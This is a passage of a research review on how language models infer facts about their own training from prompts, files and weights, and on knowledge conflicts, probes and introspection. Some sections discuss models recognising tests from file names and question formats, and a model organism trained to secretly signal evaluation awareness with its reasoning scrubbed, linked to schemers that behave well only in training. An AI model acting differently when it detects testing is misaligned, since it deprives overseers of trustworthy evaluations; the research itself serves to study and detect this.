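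K2-Think's template uses its default system message, which contains the model's name and developer, only if the programmer hasn't supplied one. Adding a system message as harmless as "Answer briefly" therefore removes the name and developer from the prompt. If the model then gives a different answer about its training, the cause may be the missing name rather than the new instruction. Researchers can avoid confusing the two causes by saving the final string that the model receives after the template is applied.

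### From a name to a training method

A name alone contains little information about training, but it can help a model recall relevant facts from its weights. For example, if a user asks Claude Opus 5 whether Anthropic trained it on a document about its values, the model could reach an answer as follows.

1. The system message gives its name as Claude Opus 5 and mentions Anthropic.
2. Its weights may contain reports that Anthropic trained an earlier Claude model on such a document and published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Opus 5's training data runs to the end of May 2026, so it could include those reports.
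3. Developers often reuse their methods.
4. It concludes that its own training probably included a similar document.

The prompt supplies only the name and the developer. The rest is stored knowledge of Anthropic's earlier practice. If Anthropic had dropped the practice for Opus 5, the model would still reach the same answer by the same steps, and the answer would be false. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model has stored anything about its own training.

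The third step, relying on past practice, is often reasonable. According to OpenAI's description of gpt-oss, for example, the company removed hazardous material from the training data with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. But this step will fail when a developer tries something new, which is also when an answer about training would be most informative.

A model's training cutoff limits how much of this reasoning it can do from memory. OpenAI published its description of gpt-oss in August 2025, more than a year after the models' training data ends. Unless fine-tuning supplied the details, the models can only guess them from what they know about earlier OpenAI models.

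### Tool descriptions, files and search results

Web search can supply the missing information. A gpt-oss model that searches for its own name could find OpenAI's description of its pretraining data as text only, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It could then describe its training accurately without having stored any of these facts. It would have to search for "gpt-oss", though, and the default template gives its name as ChatGPT.

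A tool's instructions can reveal something about the model's situation. *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes (#76)*, a change to a template in OpenAI's repository, includes the instructions for a Python tool. From these, the model learns that its code runs in a notebook with a 120-second limit and that internet access is unknown because it "Depends on the cluster", meaning the group of linked computers that runs the code. These details don't show whether the model is in training, in a test or working for a customer.

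The model could infer more about its training from files and error messages. For example, a coding task might be in a folder called "rl_run_12", with a settings file that contains the line "max_reward: 10". The model knows from its training text that "rl" often stands for reinforcement learning and that this method uses rewards, so it might conclude that it is in training and that the highest score is 10. If its code then fails with an error from a script called "hidden_tests.py", it might also conclude that the score depends on tests it can't see.

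These conclusions could easily be wrong. Hidden tests are common in ordinary software work, and a programmer who works on reinforcement learning would have the same files, so the model could mistake someone else's training run for its own. To measure how well a model uses such clues, an experimenter would have to include both cases, with similar files in each.

### The model's own earlier output

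If a model guesses that its data ends in October 2024, it can copy that date from its earlier reply when the user asks again. Ten matching answers in one conversation may therefore reflect a single guess, so researchers have to ask in separate conversations.

The text may also lose signs of doubt. Qwen-3 can write out its reasoning before it replies. According to Hugging Face, the model's template deletes the reasoning from all replies before the user's latest message. If the model wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered "October 2024", later prompts include the date without the uncertainty.

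Earlier replies may come from a different model, since users can switch models mid-conversation. Anthropic's message warns Opus 5 about this, but a model without that warning could treat another model's statements as its own.

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes where it got a fact. In Moonshot AI's *Which Model Are You?*, a chat that a user shared, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it knew its name from its system prompt, and quoted the line. This is plausible, because an app can add its own system prompt even though Moonshot AI has removed the default one from the downloadable version. But such statements can be wrong, as Claude Opus 4.5's was. A better check would be to run the downloadable version of Kimi without a system prompt and see whether it still gives its name.

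### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

The style of a model's earlier replies may also identify it, even if they don't state its name. Berglund and colleagues named a chatbot in the prompt and tested whether the model behaved like it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, showing a model examples of a chatbot's behaviour and asking for the chatbot's name. Abduction means choosing the explanation that best fits an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained.

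They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they wrote five questions and answers about its habits and expanded these to 300. They checked that none contained an example of the behaviour, so the models couldn't match the test conversations to training examples.

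In the test, the model was given a conversation in which the assistant had already replied as one of the chatbots would. The user then asked for the assistant's name and a description of its behaviour. The replies appeared as the model's own, so the user was in effect asking which chatbot had written them. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each number of example replies.

The experiment worked for Pangolin with GPT-4o. With no example replies, the model called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time and almost never gave another chatbot's name. Part of the final figure reflects an existing preference for that name, but the increase came from the German text.

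GPT-4o did not recognise Albatross or Axolotl, and was even less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o mini did not recognise any of the three chatbots. The models described the behaviour correctly more often than they gave the right name. This is unsurprising because the behaviour was visible in the conversation, while the name was only in the weights.

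Imran and colleagues suggest that Axolotl and Albatross may be harder to produce because their names split into more tokens. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'. Pangolin's German replies are also much easier to notice than Axolotl's unusual number of initial vowels. To recognise Albatross, the model has to know that the answers are wrong.

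The model might recognise the chatbot in two steps, first working out that the assistant answers in German and then recalling which chatbot does so. Or training may have linked the name so closely to the behaviour that German text directly makes "Pangolin" more likely. Imran and colleagues propose, but did not test, questions that would help to distinguish these possibilities, such as which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the assistant has the name of an amphibian. A simple association would not be enough to answer them.

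In a second experiment, the researchers moved the examples from the prompt into training. Over seven rounds, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while one that hadn't been trained on them needed all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often than before in rounds one to five, but less often from round six. It may have forgotten the descriptions as training continued. GPT-4o mini learned the behaviour no faster with the descriptions than without them.

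The first experiment suggests that deleting a model's name from the prompt may not stop it from working out facts about its training. If its weights contain descriptions of how particular models write, it might identify itself from its own earlier replies and then recall other facts about that model. But this worked for only one conspicuous habit, and two commercial assistants differ less than Pangolin and Axolotl do. A new model's training data would also mostly describe older models, so it might well choose the wrong name.

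### Clues in the question, including that it is a test

Questions can contain facts too. A model asked "Did training with human feedback make you more agreeable?" can learn from the question that its developer used human feedback. Answer options also make guessing easier. Suppose a question about the cutoff offers March 2019, January 2026 and June 2028. A model can rule out June 2028 if its system message gives a date in mid-2026, and March 2019 if it remembers events from 2023. It can then choose January 2026, the right answer, without knowing its cutoff. Experimenters can remove these clues by changing the options and the wording.

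A question's format can also reveal that it comes from a test. Real users seldom ask for the letter of the correct answer from four options. A model that has read thousands of exam questions can recognise this format. If it has a search tool, it can also look up the question and may find the name of the test. Whether a test is under way isn't strictly a fact about training, but it matters for scheming.

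Developers often measure this recognition by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions a test, which can miss much of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. Asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The later question may itself have prompted the model to consider whether it had been tested, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show how often it recognised tests while working.

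### A stored rule with an inferred trigger

Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a property researchers want to study. Their model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, puts a section sign (§) in its reply when it classifies the prompt as a test. This rule is stored in the model's weights, but whether it applies depends on the prompt.

They first used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), training the model on about 164,000 generated documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The model then added the sign in tests, but it also wrote at length about whether to do so. In one set of checks, 55% of its outputs used the word "marker" or a related phrase.

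In the second phase, the researchers removed these discussions by having another model edit the written reasoning, then training their own model to prefer the edited versions. The final model used such phrases in about 0.1% of outputs. It still sometimes mentioned that a question looked like one from a test, though far less often than the original model did. On exam-style benchmarks, it did so in up to 20% of cases.

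The researchers then varied the system message and counted how often the sign appeared. The original model almost never produced it.

| Prompts | No added message | "You are an X100 model" | X100, under evaluation | X100, not under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
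| Messages from real users (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

With the weights fixed, adding one sentence about evaluation made the result occur most of the time instead of almost never on three of these benchmarks. With no added message, the result on the exam questions depended on training. The sign therefore depends on both stored knowledge and context under the causal test for the source of an answer.

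The model mainly responded to the format of the questions, not to the original model's suspicions about a user's intentions. The sign appeared on 72% of prompts where the original model had mentioned a test-like question, compared with 17% of other prompts. It was less common where the original model had written that the user seemed to be testing it, appearing on 11% of those prompts and 24% of others.

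This may partly be habit. The second phase trained the model on benchmark questions with the sign in the reply and on real users' messages without it, so the model could have learned to add the sign to anything that resembles an exam without recalling the rule about X100 models. The results in the last column suggest that this is not the full explanation, because the sign almost disappears when the message states that no evaluation is under way, even though the exam questions keep their format. Donnelly and colleagues list the sentence about evaluation among the messages added in the second phase, but not its opposite, so the model seems to have connected the sign with evaluation more generally.

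When another message told the model that an enterprise customer was using it, the sign still appeared on 98% of the MMLU questions. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because customers can test models too.

A more serious limit is that the model rarely added the sign on tasks with tools, even when told in the message that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these tasks and the ones in training. The experiment therefore reveals little about whether models use file names or error messages to recognise a test.

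The rule was about behaviour, not about how developers trained the model, but a schemer that planned to behave well only during training would need the same two parts, a stored plan and a way to tell from its context that training was under way. Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear. They tested three families of methods, scoring each by how often it ranked a reply with the sign above one without it, where 50% is chance. The best version of each had a median score between 63% and 72% across four benchmarks, but on one benchmark none did clearly better than chance.

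## Which source the model uses when both are available, and whether that can be detected

Suppose a model's weights store December 2023 as the end of its training data, but its system message gives January 2024 because a host edited the chat template. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between stored knowledge and the prompt a knowledge conflict.

When the system message and the weights hold different dates, a model's answer suggests which source it used, which makes such conflicts useful in experiments. For example, if the system message says January 2024 and the weights hold December 2023, an answer of "January 2024" probably came from the system message, and "December 2023" probably came from the weights. To find out which date the weights hold, the experimenter first has to ask the model for the date with no date in the prompt.

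### How often the prompt wins

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each model answered first with only the question in the prompt and then with a false sentence added. The study used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how firmly models store facts about it, since training text probably mentions popular subjects more often.

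The "three regimes" are the situations in which the model saw the false sentence. In the first, the sentence came directly before the question. In the second, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In the third, the prompt told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "well known" refer to the bottom and top thirds of subjects by page views, and the last column covers 100 of the questions.

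| Model | Sentence only, obscure | Sentence only, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

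When the false sentence simply preceded the question, the models nearly always repeated it, and only Llama often gave the correct answer when the fact was well known. Some of these cases weren't real conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge, because the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, and some of the wrong answers were probably guesses. But most models usually gave the false answer even when they had the right one stored. In a variant where the user's message quoted the model's earlier answer before the false sentence, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude did so for 93%.

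Most models resisted the false answer more often when their own answer was in the conversation, especially on well-known facts. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of a false answer by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Gemini's estimate was the least certain because the model seldom kept its own answer, and the effect for Gemini disappeared in some checks. The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results section shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.

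A model that keeps its earlier answer may be copying it instead of recalling the fact again. But models kept answers about famous films more often than answers about obscure ones, and copying alone can't explain that difference because both are equally easy to copy.

The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When instructed to rely only on the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini rarely did. The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the models evidently kept the answers that the false sentence had displaced, so a statement in the prompt can change what a model reports without removing what it has stored. If a tester tells a model that its conversations never affect training,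 the model may repeat this while its weights still store the opposite.

The quality of the false text may matter too, and Jeripity Venkata uses it to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a single name in a passage, so the other details still fitted the original answer, and models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the two studies are three years apart, so the models differed as well. A system message with an edited cutoff line but descriptions of events that fit the old date would resemble the passages in Longpre and colleagues' study.

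Text can suppress a stored answer even when it doesn't contradict it. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who tested six models in three subject areas and found that added context suppressed a trained answer in over 60% of cases, even when the context was irrelevant. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, might stop a model from naming a film's director. Newer models may be less affected. But if the effect extends to system messages, several pages about formatting and tools could stop a model from reporting its cutoff. An experimenter who deletes only the date from a long message and gets "I don't know" should therefore repeat the question with an otherwise empty prompt.

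These results suggest that a model will usually report a date in the system message rather than one stored in its weights, and that asking it to ignore the message may lead it to report the stored date. However, the same request could also produce a generic guess such as October 2023, and researchers could tell the two apart only by changing the training.

### Reading the source from the model's activity

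When the weights and the prompt agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used, but the model's internal activity might. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to identify the source with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

To train a probe, the researchers needed answers whose source they already knew. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, picked out names from the text, and tested each model's memory of each name with a question, a short dialogue and an unfinished passage. If the model produced the name in any of these tests, they deleted it from the passage so the model would have to recall it. If the model failed all three, they left the name in so the model could read it. They deleted a different name from these passages so that both kinds had a deletion. Each passage ended with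 an unfinished sentence that called for the tested name. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the early layers, activity looked much the same for recalled and read names. The two began to separate in the middle layers. The main probe takes a weighted average of the activity in all layers and calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · Σ *α*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*),

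where *h*ₗ is the activity in layer *l*, *α*ₗ is the weight on that layer, *w* and *b* are learned values, and σ converts the result to a probability *p* that the model recalled the name. At the first piece of the model's answer, the probe relied most on layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen.

Brink and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The main probe reached 0.91 to 0.92 at the start of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A slightly more complex version had the best score, 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording partly indicated which source the model used, but far from completely.

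Another possible explanation is that the probe detects whether a fact is stored, not whether the model used it, because the model knew all the names labeled as recalled and none of those labeled as read. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions the model could answer from either memory or the accompanying passage. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as read from the passage, which it wouldn't have done if it only detected stored facts. The researchers conclude that models mostly use the prompt when both sources are available, but this assumes the probe is right, since nothing else in the experiment shows which source the model used.

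When the researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it had not learned to classify every answer that follows a passage as read. This doesn't contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues that irrelevant text suppresses trained answers, because a model can draw on its memory and still answer wrongly.

In a harder test, the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. The main probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the more complex version's fell to 54%, which is close to chance. Both probes apparently rely partly on whether the answer repeats a word from the prompt. Some of the classifications counted as errors may be correct, though, because seeing the word could have helped the model produce it.

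The main probe was 92% to almost 100% accurate on ordinary question-answering data from other sources. It did worse, with F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, when a false statement in the prompt contradicted the model's stored knowledge. This was still better than an earlier probe that its developers had trained on such conflicts.

The probe scored lowest on facts about companies and their products, with 0.37 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. Brink and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such facts in the training examples. "Which company built you?" is a similar question, so the probe may be least reliable on one of the most common questions about a model's origin. Adding suitable examples might fix this. Each model also needs its own probe, and further training the model may make that probe unreliable.

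### Deleting text and measuring the effect

Another approach, called context attribution, is to delete part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. This works well when the prompt is the only source. But if the weights also hold the cutoff date, deleting the line that states it from the system message barely changes the answer's probability, so that line gets the same low score as an irrelevant one.

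Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such methods on three models. They fine-tuned the models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held back another. For each multiple-choice question, they gave the model three passages from each collection as context, then used the attribution scores to label each passage as already in the weights or new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different threshold for turning scores into labels wouldn't have helped.

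The design made the task difficult. Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before, to be sure that fine-tuning had supplied the knowledge. Deleting a passage of either kind may have little effect on the answers to such questions. Their labels also record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning documents, and a model could learn a passage in training without using it for the answer. The result shows that these scores can't identify what is in the weights, but the source of an answer could still leave a trace inside the model.

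For three of the four methods, the scores tended to be lower after fine-tuning, as expected if the models needed the prompt less. Comparing a passage's score before and after training may therefore reveal something that a single score doesn't, but it requires access to both versions of the model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

Trinh and colleagues argue that the probe from Brink and colleagues can't separate the sources within a context either, but they didn't test it. The two sets of results are compatible. The probe measures activity inside the network, where recall and reading may look different even when they lead to the same answer, while most deletion methods only measure how the answer changes. Running the probe on the cybersecurity questions would be a fairer comparison. It would also be useful because the experimenters know what fine-tuning put into the weights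 in that case.

### Asking the model which source prevailed

Asking the model which source it used would be simpler. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly presented a memorised document as part of its system message, but one error doesn't show that models can never identify the source. A model can often infer a likely source by checking whether its prompt contains the answer. This is in-context inference, which anyone with the same prompt could do. The check doesn't help when the prompt and the weights both contain the answer, because the model would then need some information about its own processing.

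In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", followed by a question about the capital. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. They measured how strongly each candidate answer, Paris from the weights and New York from the prompt, was present in the model's activity during that reasoning.

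They called this measure Belief Dominance. They took the activity from one layer at one step and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that piece of activity scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. Averaging over all steps *i* and layers *l* gives

BD(*b*) = (1/*NL*) Σᵢ Σₗ *ψ*(*h*ᵢₗ, *b*),

where *b* is the candidate answer, *h*ᵢₗ is the activity, *ψ* is the score of 0 or 1, and *N* and *L* are the numbers of steps and layers. Subtracting New York's score from Paris's shows which answer dominated.

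With no false claim in the prompt, the median difference favoured the stored answer by 0.61 for Llama and 0.45 for Gemma. A plain false claim reduced it to 0.21 for Llama and reversed it to −0.35 for Gemma. Claims credited to Britannica moved it further towards the prompt than claims credited to an anonymous Reddit post. Amplifying the losing answer inside the network shifted the final choice towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the measure captures something that influences the answer, though a shift didn't always change the answer.

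The researchers then tested whether models could predict their own scores. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label new ones. The prompt didn't explain what the labels meant. Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The labels were unevenly distributed, and the reported F1 scores imply that in at least one case, always choosing the most common label would have been right more than half the time. But the models' F1 scores were much higher than that strategy would get, so they had learned something about the labels.

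Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether that information had to come from the model's internal state. They trained simple classifiers on the same data but gave them only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers received each name as the fixed list of numbers that represents it before the model's first layer, and did not receive the false claim or its supposed source. The table compares how often the models and the classifiers chose the correct label.

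| Predictor | Llama, stored answer | Llama, prompt's answer | Gemma, stored answer | Gemma, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers matched or beat the models in every column, so the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers learn better, because they trained on 450 examples and the models saw only 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the relevant property is how common a name is. This fits the finding by Jeripity Venkata that models' answers about popular subjects are harder to change. If so, a model could predict that a false claim won't change its answer about a famous fact without observing anything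 about its own processing.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two further results that favour self-monitoring. In one, they inserted activity representing the false answer into Gemma, and its share of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, although the prompt stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that this would also happen if Gemma were calculating its prediction from the names, because the insertion would disturb that calculation.

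The other result is that, where Llama's and Gemma's scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. Both models saw the same names, so how common a name is in general wouldn't explain this advantage. Each model's own familiarity with the names might, since two models trained on different text will know different names well. Testing this would require classifiers that use each model's familiarity with the names but not its activity during the task.

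Even a clear success would not show that a model can say where an answer came from, because these models chose numbered labels with no stated meaning, and nobody asked them whether they had used the prompt or their memory. In separate experiments, Singh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other evidence that models can monitor their own states.

### When a report and a behaviour share a cause

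*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes a different check, which is whether the same parts of the network produce both a model's report and the behaviour it describes. If they do, the report is more likely to be true because of the behaviour and not by coincidence. The check is relevant to training because the study used preferences that the researchers had instilled by fine-tuning.

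The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They chose these preferences at random and never stated them in the training data, so the model could learn them only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight a character gave to each feature.

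The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. During that time, the stored preferences moved to earlier layers, which may have made them available to the parts of the network that produce reports.

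To test for a shared cause, the researchers trained small add-ons for the model at each of these two stages, each for one new character. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the 32 with inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for either task were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the choices depended most on layer 49.

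The scores overlapped too much to judge any single model. All the accurate models came from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the stage itself may explain some of the difference. A model with low similarity could still report correctly, for example by recalling a separate description of itself.

This check works for a fact about training only if the fact also affects something the model does besides answering questions about it. If training rewarded flattery, researchers could compare the parts of the network that produce the model's flattering replies with the parts that produce its statement that flattery was rewarded. A match would suggest that the statement comes from what training changed, but not that the model remembers being rewarded. For a cutoff date, the best behaviour to compare may be the point at which the model starts saying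 that an event is too recent for it to know about.

### From encyclopedia facts to facts about training

Most of this evidence concerns public facts, such as capital cities, film directors and names in Wikipedia. It would apply to facts about a model's training only if the weights held a specific answer. Models answered many of the encyclopedia questions correctly without help, but the cutoff dates they report are often wrong or look like generic guesses. Overriding a guess with a prompt shows little about whether the prompt would also override a date the model had learned thoroughly through fine-tuning.

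Stored cutoff dates might also be harder to override with information in the context than their rarity suggests. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which models were less likely to accept new information about facts that change or that people dispute than about facts that never change. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. A given model's cutoff doesn't change, but training text contains many cutoffs for different models, which could have a similar effect. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but that study mostly used stable facts and counted edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question.

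The position of the conflicting text may also matter. Jeripity Venkata put every false sentence in the user's messages and used no system message. Developers train models to follow system messages, so a cutoff date there might have more influence, but the pages of text around it could weaken that influence. Augenstein reports that models use context more when it is direct and assertive, as a line stating a cutoff date is, and less faithfully when it is long. Augenstein also warns that artificial test data exaggerates the effect of conflicts, which are rare in the documents that search tools retrieve.

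The probes would carry over only if recalling a fact about itself produces the same kind of internal activity in a model as recalling a name from Wikipedia. This isn't certain, because most encyclopedia facts come from pretraining, whereas facts about a new model probably come from fine-tuning. An experimenter could check by teaching several copies of a model different cutoff dates, confirming that each copy reports the date it was taught with an empty prompt, and then running the probes with and without the date in the prompt.

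## The same facts learned by training and read in the prompt

When the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the prompt. Often, though, a fact comes from only one of these sources, and the source may affect what the model can do with it. To measure any difference, researchers give a model the same documents once as training data and once as text in the prompt, and ask the same questions each time. Most of these experiments use facts that are unrelated to AI and invented, so the model can't already know them.

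### Where reading does better

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on a set of documents. In the other, they left its weights unchanged and put the documents in the prompt, or a random eighth of them when the set was very large. They scored the model by whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The prompt never listed the options, so the model couldn't find the answer by comparing them.

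One set of documents, which Berglund and colleagues wrote for an earlier study, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence gives the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gives the description and compares the right name with three wrong ones. Gemini was right almost every time when the documents were in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

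The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. Its training data also covered a second group of celebrities, whose descriptions sometimes came before their names. Training taught the model to give these names after a description, so it preferred them whichever celebrity was described. The low score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to make the deduction. The same bias could affect a test of what a model knows about its training. If many fine-tuning documents end with the name "Claude Opus 4.7", the model may give that name whenever a question asks for a model's name.

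The other documents use nonsense words, so the model can't rely on what it learned in pretraining. One set contains a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test is whether the model then rates "glon are less dangerous than femp" as more likely than "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another contains 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp.

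The largest set describes an invented world. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, kept the relations between them, and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a made-up word. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about this world and tested four kinds of conclusion.

| Test | In the documents | Correct conclusion |
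|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same, in other words but in the same order |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Held-out category | Nothing about gruds except that they are abmes | Whatever follows from that one fact |

Models did better overall when they read the facts in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on them. The advantage was clearest for reversals and syllogisms and smaller for rephrasings. Held-out categories were hard either way, and reading barely helped.

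The general pattern had three exceptions. First, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in the invented world, probably because the model could use other facts instead. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing any sentence. Second, replacing the celebrities' names with unfamiliar nonsense words made the documents harder to read, and Gemini did much worse with them in the prompt. Third, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, when it read the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage of reading therefore depends on the model's ability to reason over a long prompt.

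Facts about training differ in how closely they connect to other training data. A new model's cutoff date is isolated, like a celebrity's description, because little else in the data would let anyone deduce it. A model has more ways to arrive at the fact that its developer used human feedback, because a large body of text describes how companies train chatbots.

### Why the weights hold one direction

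If every sentence names Barrington before the film, next-word prediction never requires the model to predict Barrington's name from the film. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation by changing what the model has to predict. Before each complete sentence, they added a copy with some words blanked out, so that the model had to fill in the blanks from words on either side.

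With ordinary training, accuracy on reversals was close to zero. With the blanks, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 45% on the celebrities and 17% on the nonsense comparisons. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the first name in a sentence, so the model learned to produce a name from a description only if training had sometimes made it do so.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The models' internal activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. However, the researchers looked only for linear relationships, so a more complicated link could exist.

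Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that reversals are one case of a wider problem, in which training stores information in a form that suits the task at hand and the model may be unable to use it for a different task. They demonstrated this with invented codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. They trained a small model from scratch on the definitions of many codebooks and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the messages, so those symbols appeared only in the definitions.

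The model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. But when it had to encode them from memory, it almost always failed. This is a stronger result than the reversal curse, because here the model could state the fact in full.

Performance recovered when the researchers retrieved the right document and put it back into the prompt, but the model also needed training examples of drawing a conclusion from text that came just before. In a similar experiment with reversals, a model trained without such examples got only about 12% right, even with the relevant document in its prompt.

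### Adding the conclusions to the training data

If training stores only what the documents spell out, one remedy is to write out what they imply. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the full set of documents and asked it to connect each one with the rest. They then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data, so the reasoning was done at training time instead of when a question was asked. The fine-tuned Gemini did about as well on the celebrities as it did with the documents in its prompt, and it did better on many of the other tests.

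Adding conclusions to the training data helps only with the facts that someone has expanded in this way. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about two invented worlds and added conclusions for only one of them. On the other world, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. It had learned extra facts about the first world but had not gained a general ability to draw such conclusions from memory.

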